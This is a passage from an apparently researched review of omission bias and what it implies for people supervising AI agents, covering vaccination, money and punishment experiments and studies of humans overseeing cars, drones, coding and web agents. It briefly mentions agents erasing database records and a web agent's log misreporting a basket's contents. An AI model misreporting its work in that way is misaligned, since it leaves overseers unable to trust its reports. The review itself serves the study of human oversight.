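But the scale cannot be the whole explanation, because students used the same scale when the deaths came from a vaccine that failed to work, and their average answer rose from 5.5 to 7.1. In the medical study, Spranca and colleagues also swapped the figures, so that treatment was the more harmful option. Students then gave treatment the higher rating in only 3 of 144 comparisons (2%), whereas they had given inaction the higher rating in 13% of comparisons when it was more harmful. Some people do favour inaction even when it leads to greater harm,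 though far fewer than the vaccination averages suggest.

Whether the preference is a mistake depends on what the person is trying to achieve. A parent who would feel guiltier about a side effect than about the flu can avoid that guilt by refusing the vaccine. Ritov and Baron object that the child bears the risk while the parent avoids the regret, and they call this justification "a kind of selfishness". The same objection applies to a supervisor who risks the company's records to avoid the discomfort of causing an outage.

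### Experiments with real money

The studies above asked people what they would do or think in an imaginary situation. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* (Gärtner and Sandberg, 2017) tested whether people behave more selfishly when they can do so by remaining passive. In its first experiment, each participant faced two ways of dividing money with an anonymous person in the same room. One gave the participant 90 Danish kroner (about $14) and the other person 10. The alternative gave each of them 70.

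One of the options was already ticked. One group had to press a button to confirm it, while the other could let a 40-second timer run out and the computer would carry it out. In both groups, anyone who wanted the alternative had to tick it and press a button. People in the second group could therefore take the larger share without touching anything.

Gärtner and Sandberg tried to rule out other reasons for doing nothing. The time limit was 40 seconds, and nobody in a pilot study had needed more than 22 to choose. Participants practised beforehand, answered comprehension questions, and could earn a tiny amount by moving sliders while they waited. They made 14 choices with different sums of money, and the computer picked one for payment.

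Participants were not significantly more likely to take the selfish option when they could choose it by doing nothing. Two further experiments, both online, had the same result. Gärtner and Sandberg suggest that when people are more selfish through inaction in ordinary life, the causes are factors such as a suggested option, the effort of acting or a failure to notice that there is a choice. A supervisor watching an agent may face all of these, so a test of omission bias would similarly have to control for them.

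The experiments do not rule out omission bias in supervision. A participant who took the 90 kroner only denied someone a gain, whereas a needless stop takes a working service away from customers. Participants were also choosing between their own interest and someone else's, while a supervisor of the database agent chooses between two losses that both fall on the company.

*Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) also used money to study how people treat those who cause harm. Its 580 participants played games in which they could pay to punish one another. The main study had 210 participants in groups of five. In one version of the game, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units of money, which cost a victim 120. Two other players could then press green buttons to restore the victim's money, which cost 40 units if one pressed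 or 20 each if both did. The fifth player, a bystander, had no part in the harm.

If the red player pressed and neither green player did, the victim lost the money. The bystander could then propose fines for the red player, who had done the harm, and for the green players, who had failed to undo it. The fines took effect only if the victim agreed, and the bystander and victim shared the cost of imposing them. A second version had two red players and one green, and harm occurred only if both red players pressed and the green player did not. Punishing the omission was more efficient in that version, because only one person had to change their behaviour.

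Handfield and colleagues found that people still preferred to punish acts over omissions in both versions. A substantial minority accounted for this preference, and participants also punished omissions a good deal. Efficiency affected their choices slightly, but less than the preference for punishing acts did. Participants who thought it equally fair to punish acts and omissions tended to punish both.

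This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire rating, since participants gave up money to punish. However, the red player starts the harm and the green player only declines to repair it, so the difference in punishment may partly reflect who caused the problem. The experiment also measures how participants punish other people, so it does not show whether a green player who cared about the victim would hesitate to press the button.

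### Predicting a decision

Based on these results, observers who read about a harmful act will probably judge it more harshly, on average, than a separate group judges the matching omission, by about half a standard deviation. This prediction is most reliable when the stories resemble those researchers have used, in which a private person harms someone for a bad reason. It is less reliable when the person's job is to prevent the harm.

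A decision is harder to predict than a rating, partly because a person can judge acts more harshly and still choose to act. A slight bias will show in a rating when the two harms are equal, but it will not change a choice when inaction is clearly worse. The medical study can detect the bias only in people who count harm from their own act as more than a third worse than harm from inaction, because the 20% figure for inaction is a third higher than the 15% figure for acting.

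The database agent example shows how much the choice of study matters. The table applies the average answers from the vaccination experiments to the supervisor in veto mode, whose break-even probability was 10%. This is only an illustration, because the students were thinking about a child's death rather than a lost afternoon of service.

| Source of the estimate | Weight on harm from one's own act | Probability of error at which she would intervene |
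|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 10% |
| Highest vaccine risk accepted for one's own child | 1.8 | 17% |
| Lowest flu risk required, when the vaccine kills 1,000 in 100,000 | 10.7 | 54% |
| Lowest flu risk required, when the vaccine kills 10 in 100,000 | 258 | 97% |

A range from 17% to 97% is too wide to be of much use in designing a supervision system, but the medical choices suggest that the lower end is more realistic for most people. In 87% of those comparisons, students did not prefer the more harmful inaction, so they gave harm from their own act at most a third more weight than harm from inaction. A supervisor who gave it a third more weight would intervene once the probability of error reached about 13%. She would make the wrong choice only when that probability was between 10% and 13%, where waiting costs the company little more than stopping.

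A minority of people could behave very differently from the average. In the first vaccination experiment, some students accepted no risk of death from the vaccine, however many children it saved. A supervisor who applied the same rule to outages would never stop a machine unless she was certain it was in error. Her answers to a few well-chosen questions might identify her, which average results cannot do. *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a study of parents, reports that a stronger omission bias predicted greater reluctance to vaccinate. This finding is a correlation, and because it concerns vaccines, a test for supervisors would need choices like the ones they face at work.

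## Why does harm from acting seem worse?

Psychologists have offered four main explanations. People may see the person who acts as more of a cause of the harm, expect to regret a harmful act more, infer a worse intention from it, or choose not to act because others punish omissions less. More than one of these could influence the same decision. A person supervising an AI agent is an unusual case for all four, because she has a duty to act and because the agent looks like the cause of the damage if she waits. None of the experiments involved a person overseeing a machine, so any conclusion about supervisors is an inference.

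### Seeing the person who acts as the cause

Cushman and Young (2011) give the example that people commonly think it is worse for a doctor to give a terminally ill patient a lethal injection than to deliberately withhold life-prolonging treatment. According to the causal explanation, people blame the doctor who withholds treatment less because they see him as less of a cause of the death. He seems to let the illness kill the patient, while the doctor who gives the injection seems to cause the death himself.

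Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, compared acts and omissions. Participants judged a series of choices that traded money for the decider against painful electric shocks for an anonymous victim, such as an extra £5 for one more shock. The screen highlighted a default option, which took effect unless the decider pressed a key within a time limit to switch to the other option. Deciders switched on half the trials and did nothing on the other half, and the amounts of harm and help were the same in both halves. After each choice, participants marked a scale from 0 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy).

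In both of their studies, each with 40 participants, people blamed a decider more for switching to the harmful option than for leaving an equally harmful default in place. The gap was about 0.06 on the scale in the first study and 0.05 in the second. For the more selfish deciders, one and a half to two extra shocks would have added about as much blame. Participants also gave more praise for switching to a helpful option than for leaving an equally helpful default in place. One would expect both differences if people hold whoever acts more responsible for the result, good or bad.

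However, Siegel and colleagues did not ask participants how much each decider had caused the outcome. They varied whether the decider acted, and relied on earlier research for the claim that people see acts as more causal than omissions. Jamison and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence when they replicated the tennis and witness stories. Their participants saw a stronger link between behaviour and outcome when the person acted, and those who saw a stronger link tended to judge the behaviour as more immoral.

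It is less clear why an act seems more causal. People may think of causes as transferring force, which an omission does not do. Or they may ask what would have happened otherwise, and find it easier to imagine an act not happening than an omitted act happening. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, tested these ideas with stories that had no moral content. In one, Ned's motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. Some participants read that Ned moved the motor into that position, and others that he found it there and left it. Across three such stories, participants rated how much they agreed that the outcome happened because of what the person did or did not do. The average rating was 6.25 out of 7 for acts and 5.75 for omissions.

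Henne and colleagues then changed the rule so that the boat would start if either the motor was locked or the gear was in neutral. In the story, both conditions were met. Participants now rated leaving the motor alone as more causal (4.11) than moving it (2.72). Ned applies the same force to the motor under either rule, so transfer of force cannot explain the reversal. Both patterns appeared again in a further experiment with 1,695 people and new stories. Henne and colleagues expect moral judgements to reverse in the same way, but they did not test this. If they are right, and a network failure would have taken the database offline anyway, observers might blame the supervisor less for stopping the agent than for letting it run.

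People can also see an omission as a cause. *Marbles in inaction* (Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, 2017) found that they do so to the extent that acting would have changed the outcome. For example, people see a defender who fails to block a shot as less of a cause of the goal if the ball would have gone in anyway.

An experiment in *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) poses the main difficulty for the causal explanation. In its stories, some perpetrators could have rescued a victim but "opted out" by pressing a button that clearly had no effect on the victim. Participants judged them as harshly as perpetrators who directly caused a death. Since the button did nothing, its causal role cannot explain why pressing it removed the usual leniency towards omissions.

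The causal explanation predicts that a supervisor will be inclined to wait, because the agent is the obvious cause of any lost records, while she would be the obvious cause of an outage if she pressed stop. This inclination should be weaker if she is sure that pressing stop would save the records, since not pressing it would then seem more like a cause of the loss.

### Regret and what counts as normal

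In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to compare two investors who had both decided to invest in firm A. One switched to firm B, while the other considered switching but stayed, and both lost the same amount. People thought the investor who switched would feel more regret. Feldman and colleagues call this the action effect and report that several recent studies have replicated it. If people expect to regret a harmful act more than a harmful omission, they have a reason to choose the omission.

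Norm theory, which Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986, attributes the difference to how easily people can imagine an alternative. In one of their examples, two people have accidents while driving home from work, one on the usual route and the other on a new route chosen for the scenery. Most people expect the second driver to feel worse. It is easier to imagine that driver taking the usual road than to imagine an alternative to a routine journey. Similarly, when staying put is normal, the investor who switched can easily think "if only I had left it alone".

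As with the goalkeepers, the effect should reverse when action is the norm. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues tested this in 2002 by adding an earlier loss to the story, so that people would expect a change. The action effect became much weaker and even reversed, with participants attributing more regret to the person who had done nothing. Feldman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of normality, based on what the person has usually done, what the situation or role demands, and what other people do. Each has a separate effect on regret, and the effects add up.

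*Charting meta-analytic evidence for the action-effect* (Chambers, 2022) summarises Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman's plan for a meta-analysis of the action effect. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before their results are known, accepted the plan in September 2022. Yeung and Feldman predict that actions produce stronger positive and negative emotions than inactions, and prompt more thoughts about what might have been. They also plan to test whether the effect depends on earlier outcomes and social norms, and whether it differs between imaginary and real events. These predictions add no evidence about the size of the effect.

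Jamison and colleagues found the opposite of the classic result. Their participants attributed somewhat more regret to the person who kept quiet than to the person who acted (d between 0.19 and 0.26), even though they judged the act more immoral. This is evidence against the idea that an act seems worse because it brings more regret. It is weaker evidence against the action effect itself, because the tennis player and the witness deliberately do wrong, whereas the investors only make an unlucky choice. Participants may have assumed that a person who set out to cause harm would feel little remorse, and those who saw more intent did expect less regret.

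Regret is also a poor explanation of how people judge others. *The omission strategy* points out that, for regret to explain these judgments, observers would have to condemn a person according to how much regret they expected that person to feel. Regret more plausibly explains people's own choices, such as those in Connolly and Reb's vaccination study.

Whether a supervisor expects to regret acting more than not acting depends on which she considers normal. Her job description may make it normal to stop a faulty run, but if she has let 200 runs finish without intervening, stopping one is exceptional for her. She would probably expect to regret a needless stop more during her first, uneventful months of supervision than in the week after an agent erased a database table.

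### Reading intention into an act

A person's intention is harder to infer from an omission than from an act. John West might say nothing about the salad dressing because he wants Ivan to be ill, but he might also be distracted or unable to decide what to do. If he recommends the dressing, his intention is clearer. Kordes-de Vaal (1996), in *Intention and the omission bias*, proposed that people perceive omissions as "nondecisions". Participants in the experiments rated a person's intention, causal role and responsibility directly rather than explaining their moral judgements, because people may not know how they reach them.

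The best support for this explanation comes from an experiment in *The omission effect in moral cognition*. Pressing a button had no effect on the victim but left physical evidence that the person had chosen not to help. When people pressed it, the usual leniency toward omissions disappeared. The paper's own interpretation is slightly different. It is that accusing someone can harm the accuser unless others support the accusation, so an observer may privately suspect a bad intention but not accuse the person without evidence that others would accept.

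Inferred intention cannot explain the whole difference. Some students in Spranca and colleagues' study still judged John's recommendation to be worse than his silence, even when they thought his intention was the same in both cases. Uncertainty about intention also cannot explain why someone would choose an omission. *The omission strategy* gives the example of a person who decides to lie by omission and knows what they intend.

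Willemsen and Reuter (2016) argue in *Is there really an omission effect?* that earlier studies compared an act that broke one rule with an omission that broke a different and often weaker one. When they made the rules equivalent, the difference in moral judgement disappeared, even when the person foresaw and intended the harm. On this view, people judge omissions more mildly when no comparable rule requires action, rather than from a basic tendency to do so. Such rules are often missing because, as Handfield and colleagues note, societies tend to have more rules against doing things than against failing to do them.

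The argument depends on whether participants accept that the rules are equivalent. *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, which criticises a different set of experiments, reports that participants are often unwilling to accept researchers' assumptions about which outcome is worse or which choice a moral norm supports. It calls this an almost inherent problem with trying to swap act and omission while keeping the norms equal. If participants in Willemsen and Reuter's study thought the duty to act was stronger than the rule against acting, that belief could have cancelled out a real omission effect.

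A supervisor who clicks "acknowledge" on an alarm but doesn't intervene leaves evidence of her decision, as did the perpetrators who pressed the idle button. If the intention explanation is right, observers will treat her inaction as a choice and judge it almost as severely as an act. If company rules also require her to stop any run that deletes live records and forbid her to interrupt a sound one, Willemsen and Reuter's finding suggests that observers would blame her about equally for breaking either rule, provided the harm was the same.

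### Choosing omissions to avoid punishment

In *The omission strategy*, Peter DeScioli, John Christner and Robert Kurzban tested blame avoidance with a game for money. One player, the owner, started with $1. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, the taker received 85 cents and the owner nothing. Both players then ended up with less than if the taker had taken 90 cents, so a taker who cared only about money had no reason to wait unless someone could punish the choice.

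In half of the games, a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker at no cost. A second experiment added the option of an even split. DeScioli and colleagues also ran follow-ups of both experiments in which takers could reach the 85-cent outcome only by actively choosing it.

| How takers reached the 85-cent outcome | Share who took it when nobody could punish | Share who took it when a third player could punish |
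|---|---|---|
| Letting time run out | 28% | 51% |
| Letting time run out, with an even split available | 21% | 49% |
| Choosing it | 6% | 15% |
| Choosing it, with an even split available | 13% | 16% |

The possibility of punishment significantly increased the share only when takers could get the 85 cents by doing nothing. In the first experiment, the third players deducted an average of 14.4 cents for letting time run out and 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents. After these deductions, takers who waited would have kept an average of 70.6 cents, slightly more than the 69.2 cents for those who took the 90 cents.

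Participants did not expect takers to earn more by letting time run out. When asked afterwards, they predicted average deductions of 21 cents for waiting and 23 cents for taking 90 cents, which implies that a taker would keep 64 cents by waiting and 67 cents by acting. The predictions come from players in all three roles, so the takers' own expectations may have differed. But if takers expected the same deductions, the fine alone cannot explain why they waited. They may also have wanted to avoid disapproval.

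*Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011), a reply published the same month, argues that letting time run out may look accidental, since a taker might be confused, inattentive or undecided. On this reading, takers let time run out to hide their intention, rather than to take advantage of milder attitudes to omissions. The experiments had no check that observers saw both choices as equally intentional. The threat of punishment also gave takers more to think about in the same 15 seconds, so some of the extra omissions may have occurred because takers really failed to decide in time.

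According to the reply, people also show omission bias when avoiding blame would favor acting. In the vaccination studies, by its account, others would be more likely to punish a parent for failing to vaccinate than for vaccinating. Blame avoidance also doesn't explain why observers condemn omissions less in the first place; at most, it explains how people respond to that attitude once it exists.

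If this explanation is right, a supervisor will wait more often when she expects reviewers to punish an outage more than lost records, and less often if her employer punishes missed interventions more severely. The people reviewing her decision may also be the ones who suffered the loss. In DeScioli and colleagues' game, the victims, who were the owners of the money, judged the two choices almost equally wrong. On average, they rated letting time run out at 4.4 out of 7 for wrongness and taking 90 cents at 4.6, whereas the third players rated them at 4.3 and 5.5. A company that has lost its records may therefore judge a supervisor who waited as harshly as one who caused the loss herself.

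### Does a duty to act narrow the gap?

Haidt and Baron found a smaller gap between judgments of harmful acts and harmful omissions when the person being judged had a responsible role. Participants seemed to judge such people more by the outcome than by whether they had broken a prohibition, which would favour a supervisor who stops an automated agent to prevent a larger loss. It is less certain that her role would change what she does, because the experiments measured how participants judged other people, and a meta-analysis of omission bias found only tentative signs that responsibility matters.

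People can also be blamed because of their role, beyond what their part in causing the harm would explain. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, asked 209 people about a company that installs a cheaper spare part. In one version, the part increases emissions, and neither the manager nor the technician cares. Some participants read that the manager had made the decision, and others that the technician had. When the technician decided, participants rated the two men's causal responsibility about equally but blamed the manager significantly more. The manager was blamed no less than when he made the decision himself. When the part reduced emissions, the technician got more of the praise.

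A supervisor who leaves a doubtful run to the agent is in some ways like the manager who leaves the decision to the technician. If observers treated her the same way, she would keep the blame for a bad run but get little credit for a good one. But the technician is a person whom participants could also blame, and the manager in the story took part in the discussion instead of silently watching. Studies of crashes in which a person and a machine share control test more directly how people divide the blame.

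## Do people hold back from overriding or halting a machine?

People often fail to stop or correct a machine that is making a mistake, but there is little evidence that omission bias is the reason. In studies that checked, most of these people had not noticed the mistake. When people did know about the danger, stepping in would usually have put someone else at risk, which makes even an unbiased person hesitate.

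No published experiment appears to have given supervisors the reversed-default test, in which only the default course changes. Such an experiment would have to make acting equally easy in both versions, since a supervisor may leave an agent alone simply because stopping it takes six clicks and a password. Supervisors would also have to be equally likely to notice a fault in each version, which is difficult to arrange because a message asking for permission draws attention to what the agent is about to do. If supervisors caught more faults when the agent asked first, they might just have been paying closer attention.

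In experiments on dividing money that controlled for effort and inattention, Gärtner and Sandberg found no preference for inaction, but their participants did not supervise a machine. Researchers who have studied people supervising machines were mostly asking other questions, but their results can help show whether people who left a machine alone knew about the problem and what downsides stepping in would have had for them.

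### Self-driving cars

Björn Meder and colleagues asked 872 people what a self-driving car should do when a pedestrian suddenly appears in its path. According to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release about the research, the car could stay in its lane and brake, possibly hitting the pedestrian, or swerve and brake, possibly hitting a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, while the chance of hitting the bystander was either 50% or unknown because the car's systems could not estimate it.

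More than 85% of participants wanted the car to stay in its lane. They considered staying more acceptable than swerving even when both collisions were equally likely. This looks like omission bias, since staying in lane resembles doing nothing, but participants may have had other reasons. Traffic rules favour staying in lane, a car is easier to control when it brakes in a straight line, and swerving endangers someone who was standing safely on the pavement.

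The answers about unknown risks do not fit omission bias well. Ritov and Baron's students became more reluctant to vaccinate when they lacked information about the vaccine's side effects. Here, however, the share who wanted the car to stay in its lane fell to about 70% when the risk to the bystander was unknown. Participants may have assumed that an unknown risk was lower than 50%.

None of these people had to decide whether to override a car. Suppose a passenger's car starts to swerve, and she can press a button to keep it in its lane. She will press it if she shares the preference for staying in the lane that Meder and colleagues found, but omission bias would incline her to leave it alone. The two tendencies lead to the same behaviour only when the car is already going straight.

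In a second experiment, 766 people judged the car after learning whether it had hit anyone. When it had stayed in its lane, the outcome did not affect what they thought it should have done. When it had swerved, about 40% of those told it had missed everyone favoured swerving, compared with fewer than 20% of those told it had hit someone. A supervisor who expected such judgements would have a reason to keep the car in its lane even if she had no aversion to acting.

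### Drones

In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) had 172 civilian students and 75 cadets from the United States Air Force Academy pilot a simulated drone and decide whether to override its weapon. In the military version, the drone fired a missile at five suspected terrorists, and the pilot then learned from a message that the five were friendly soldiers. The missile killed all five unless the pilot pressed a button within ten seconds, which diverted it to another place, where it killed one person. In the firefighting version, the drone fired water missiles at a forest fire, and five firefighters appeared where a missile was about to land.

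Each participant faced three such choices. The person who would die if the missile changed course was first a peer, then a commander and finally a family member. Participants became less willing to redirect the missile as this person's value rose, and this decline was much larger in the military version than in the firefighting version.

The participants had a clear warning, so inattention is an unlikely explanation for leaving the missile alone. But someone who let it kill five soldiers to spare a relative may have been reluctant to act, or may have cared more about the relative. Christen and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which the missile is heading for the relative and pressing the button sends it towards the soldiers. There, a person who cared more about the relative would press the button, and a person who was reluctant to act would not. Some participants may also have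 failed to decide within ten seconds.

In a third version of the simulation, nobody was in danger. The drone's camera was about to photograph five people in a national park, and the pilot could redirect it to photograph one person instead. Christen and colleagues added this version to separate people's willingness to act from their moral choice. It can reveal a dislike of pressing the button but not omission bias, which requires a dislike of causing harm by pressing it.

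Even a consistent refusal to redirect the missile would not prove a bias, because pressing the button kills a person who was safe. Most people would sacrifice one person to save five in the original trolley problem, but those who refuse may be following a moral principle.

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), by Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, describes a battlefield task designed to study machine advice. Thirty-one cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy saw a grid with groups of ten allies and, on two thirds of the trials, one enemy. They pressed one arrow key to attack or another to hold fire, then pressed again to confirm. If they held fire when an enemy was present, five allies died. Attacking killed the enemy, but in the difficult trials it could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability between 10% and 50%.

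Both choices required a key press, so neither was an omission, and the experiment cannot test for omission bias. But the figures allow a rough check on whether the cadets leaned towards holding fire. The difficult trials covered 15 combinations of allies at risk and probability. Attacking had the lower expected number of allied deaths in seven, holding fire did in another seven, and the two were equal in one. With 20 allies at a 20% risk, for example, an attack would kill four on average, one fewer than holding fire. A cadet who wanted only to minimise allied deaths would therefore attack in 47% to 53% of the difficult trials.

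The cadets attacked in 54% of cases. They may have leaned slightly towards attacking because it also killed the enemy, but on average they showed no reluctance to attack. Individual cadets could have leaned either way.

The cadets received three levels of help. The screen only marked the area around the enemy where allies were at risk at the lowest level, and also showed a scale of the danger to allies at the next. The machine recommended the option with fewer expected allied deaths at the highest level. Over all trials, the cadets chose that option 94.1% of the time with the lowest level, 92.6% with the danger scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the scale and the recommendation was statistically significant. The level of help did not significantly change how often the cadets attacked.

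Participants felt less responsible when they had more help. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 84 with the lowest level of help to 72 with the scale and 59 with the recommendation. A supervisor who feels less responsible may have less reason to fear blame for a needless stop, but also less reason to prevent a loss.

In a follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), cadets faced similar decisions without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their choices in the morally difficult trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

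A cadet who follows a conservative AI will tend to hold fire, but may attack more often when the AI is aggressive. A researcher who saw only the first condition might mistake the AI's influence for the cadet's own reluctance to act.

### Programmers who missed hidden errors

Omission bias can only affect supervisors who at least suspect that something is wrong. Few of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, suspected a problem when they let an error through. The experiment assigned 36 people six tasks each, in which they used an AI agent to write short pieces of Python code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and in the last two, it contained an error that the check did not catch.

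The programmers knew that the check covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read, test or edit it, or ask the agent about it. Of the 71 tasks with a hidden error and a usable result, they fixed the error in 28 and handed over faulty code in 43. Dissanayake and colleagues examined the messages, tests and edits in each case to see how far the programmers had got.

| What happened in the 43 tasks where the error remained | Number of tasks |
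|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

The programmers had recognised the error in only four of the 43 tasks, or 9%. Omission bias could easily have played a part only in those four, and even then the programmers may have tried to fix the error and failed. When they found an error, they usually corrected it, in 28 of 32 cases.

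Their confidence also suggests that they had not held back a suspicion that the code was wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone who suspected an error would probably have given a lower rating.

The programmers had little reason to hold back. The agent had already finished its work, and correcting the code harmed nobody. When the automatic check failed, they had to get it to pass before they could move on, so those tasks are not evidence of whether they would have left a known error alone.

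Some of the checks came close to exposing the problem. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither the example supplied with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily have revealed this. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero. The difficulty was thinking of the right test, not deciding whether to act on the result.

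People also sometimes choose not to check a machine's output. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One knew that accepting output without checking it was a bad habit and blamed a lack of discipline. A programmer in the main experiment said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. Not checking is also an omission, but the motive here is to save effort rather than to avoid causing harm.

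The programmers' alertness may have changed from one task to the next. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had written a correct piece of code in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, changes in trust or attention explain it better than a general reluctance to act, because one correct answer should hardly affect that reluctance.

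### People watching agents on the web

Supervisors also missed errors by agents that use a web browser. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company supervising an agent called Magentic-UI. The agent worked on three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a basket, listing recipes and comparing the price of aquarium tickets. Participants could edit its plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse irreversible actions.

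Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical trouble, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task. These rates depend on the agent and the tasks, and a more capable agent would presumably make fewer errors. One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order, read in the agent's log that the basket held three items, and believed it, although the browser showed only two items.

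In another attempt, a participant noticed an error in the list of recipes but accepted it, apparently because it did not matter much. A supervisor with omission bias would also knowingly let an error stand, but out of concern that correcting it might do harm.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then asked another 12 people to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Participants still accepted wrong answers, often because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Reluctance to interrupt cannot explain these mistakes, because participants had to give a verdict and had no running agent to stop. In a final study with 12 participants, a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

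Some supervisors stop agents readily, even when approval requires no action. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people completed eight tasks on websites themselves and oversaw an agent on eight other tasks. The sites contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. To oversee the agent, participants watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator. The researchers counted letting a recording play on as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

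Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. The setup was a form of veto mode, so a reluctance to act should have led them to approve too much. People who oversaw the agent avoided manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 dark patterns, equally often for four and less often for two. With pre-selected settings, for example, the avoidance rate was 80% for those overseeing the agent and 33% for those working alone.

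The supervisors may not deserve all the credit. Tang and colleagues had chosen the agent that avoided most dark patterns in an earlier test, so it may have avoided some of them without help. Each rate also comes from only about 11 sessions. Participants lost nothing by stopping the agent, because they were watching a recording that used invented personal details. They might have been slower to stop an agent halfway through booking their own flight.

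Participants reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when they oversaw the agent and in 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to work out for themselves why it had made a choice. Inattention and workload could therefore explain many of the approvals, although some participants may have noticed a dark pattern and let the agent continue anyway.

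Records of people taking over from agents show why they step in, but not why they hold back. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent. The participants took over when the agent made mistakes, got stuck, went against their preferences or could not operate part of a page. The prospect of serious harm also led some to take control in advance to prevent a mistake, especially one they could not undo.

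Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by how often and when they stepped in, how much they did, and whether they handed control back. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users also intervened infrequently, usually late in a task, and tended to keep control afterwards. "Hands-on" users took turns with the agent, while "collaborative" users stepped in earlier and for shorter periods.

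A hands-off user may be satisfied with the agent, inattentive, or reluctant to interrupt it, and the recorded clicks look the same in each case. The takeover users' late interventions are also hard to interpret, because these users may have put off a decision or the problem may have appeared only near the end.

### A missing income

*The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (AbdElazim, Islam and Milani, 2026) explicitly tests for omission bias in a survey of 51 people, most with technical jobs, who were asked to correct small tables of personal records. One record was missing a volunteer's income, and participants could fill in a value or leave the field blank. Thirty-four of them (67%) left it blank, significantly more than an even split (p = 0.012), and the researchers concluded that the participants had a robust omission bias.

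Most participants preferred leaving the field blank to entering a guess, but that may have been the better choice. AbdElazim and colleagues consider zero a reasonable value because volunteer work is unpaid. A volunteer could still have a pension or a part-time job, though, and someone using the data later might take the zero for a recorded fact. An even split is also an arbitrary standard, because if the evidence favours leaving the field blank, unbiased people should do so nearly every time.

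In the survey, people who think a blank is more accurate and people who are reluctant to act would both leave the field blank. Reversing the default would distinguish them, because if a program had already entered zero, the first group would delete it and the second would leave it. The scenario also had no machine to stop, so even a clear result would be indirect evidence about whether supervisors hold back from stopping one.

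AbdElazim and colleagues also tested whether people defer to a machine. Participants chose the most likely level of education for a 35-year-old teacher, then learned that an automated model had suggested high school. Only five of the 51 changed their answer to match it. They had reason to doubt the suggestion because it conflicted with the teacher's occupation, but a reluctance to act would also have led them to keep their answers.

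### People who override machines

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode a risk-scoring tool when deciding which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the staff's decisions after the county introduced the tool, which combined hundreds of pieces of administrative data into one score. County guidelines strongly encouraged staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

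The tool sometimes miscalculated information about a family's history, which made its scores wrong. Gupta's summary of the paper (*Research summary*, 2020) reports that the staff's decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores on their screens. Staff investigated some cases with low displayed scores because the call or the records worried them. Gupta attributes this to their experience and their access to the original data.

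Opening an investigation intrudes on a family, so staff who were especially averse to causing harm by acting had a reason to accept a low score. On the whole, they did not simply follow the wrong scores. However, they had to decide on every call, and investigating suspected abuse was the purpose of the job. The finding shows that trained people will override a machine when they have the information to do so, but not how they would behave if the machine carried on unless they stopped it.

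People can also intervene freely and make the results worse. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova had 292 people in Switzerland predict how well American high-school students had scored in a maths test. Participants received recommendations from a statistical model or another person, and knew both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. Of the participants, 184 could adjust each recommendation before submitting it, while the other 108 could not. They could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accurate predictions, on top of a fixed payment.

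The adjustments reduced accuracy. Participants were less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes this as a failure to act as an emergency brake.

Omission bias is a poor explanation for this pattern. It would make people adjust too little in general, but it doesn't explain why they would leave the largest errors alone and change the smaller ones. The participants probably could not tell which recommendations were wrong, because they received no feedback and had only a short profile of each student. A profile that led to a wrong recommendation, such as that of a promising student who did badly on the day, may well have misled the participants too.

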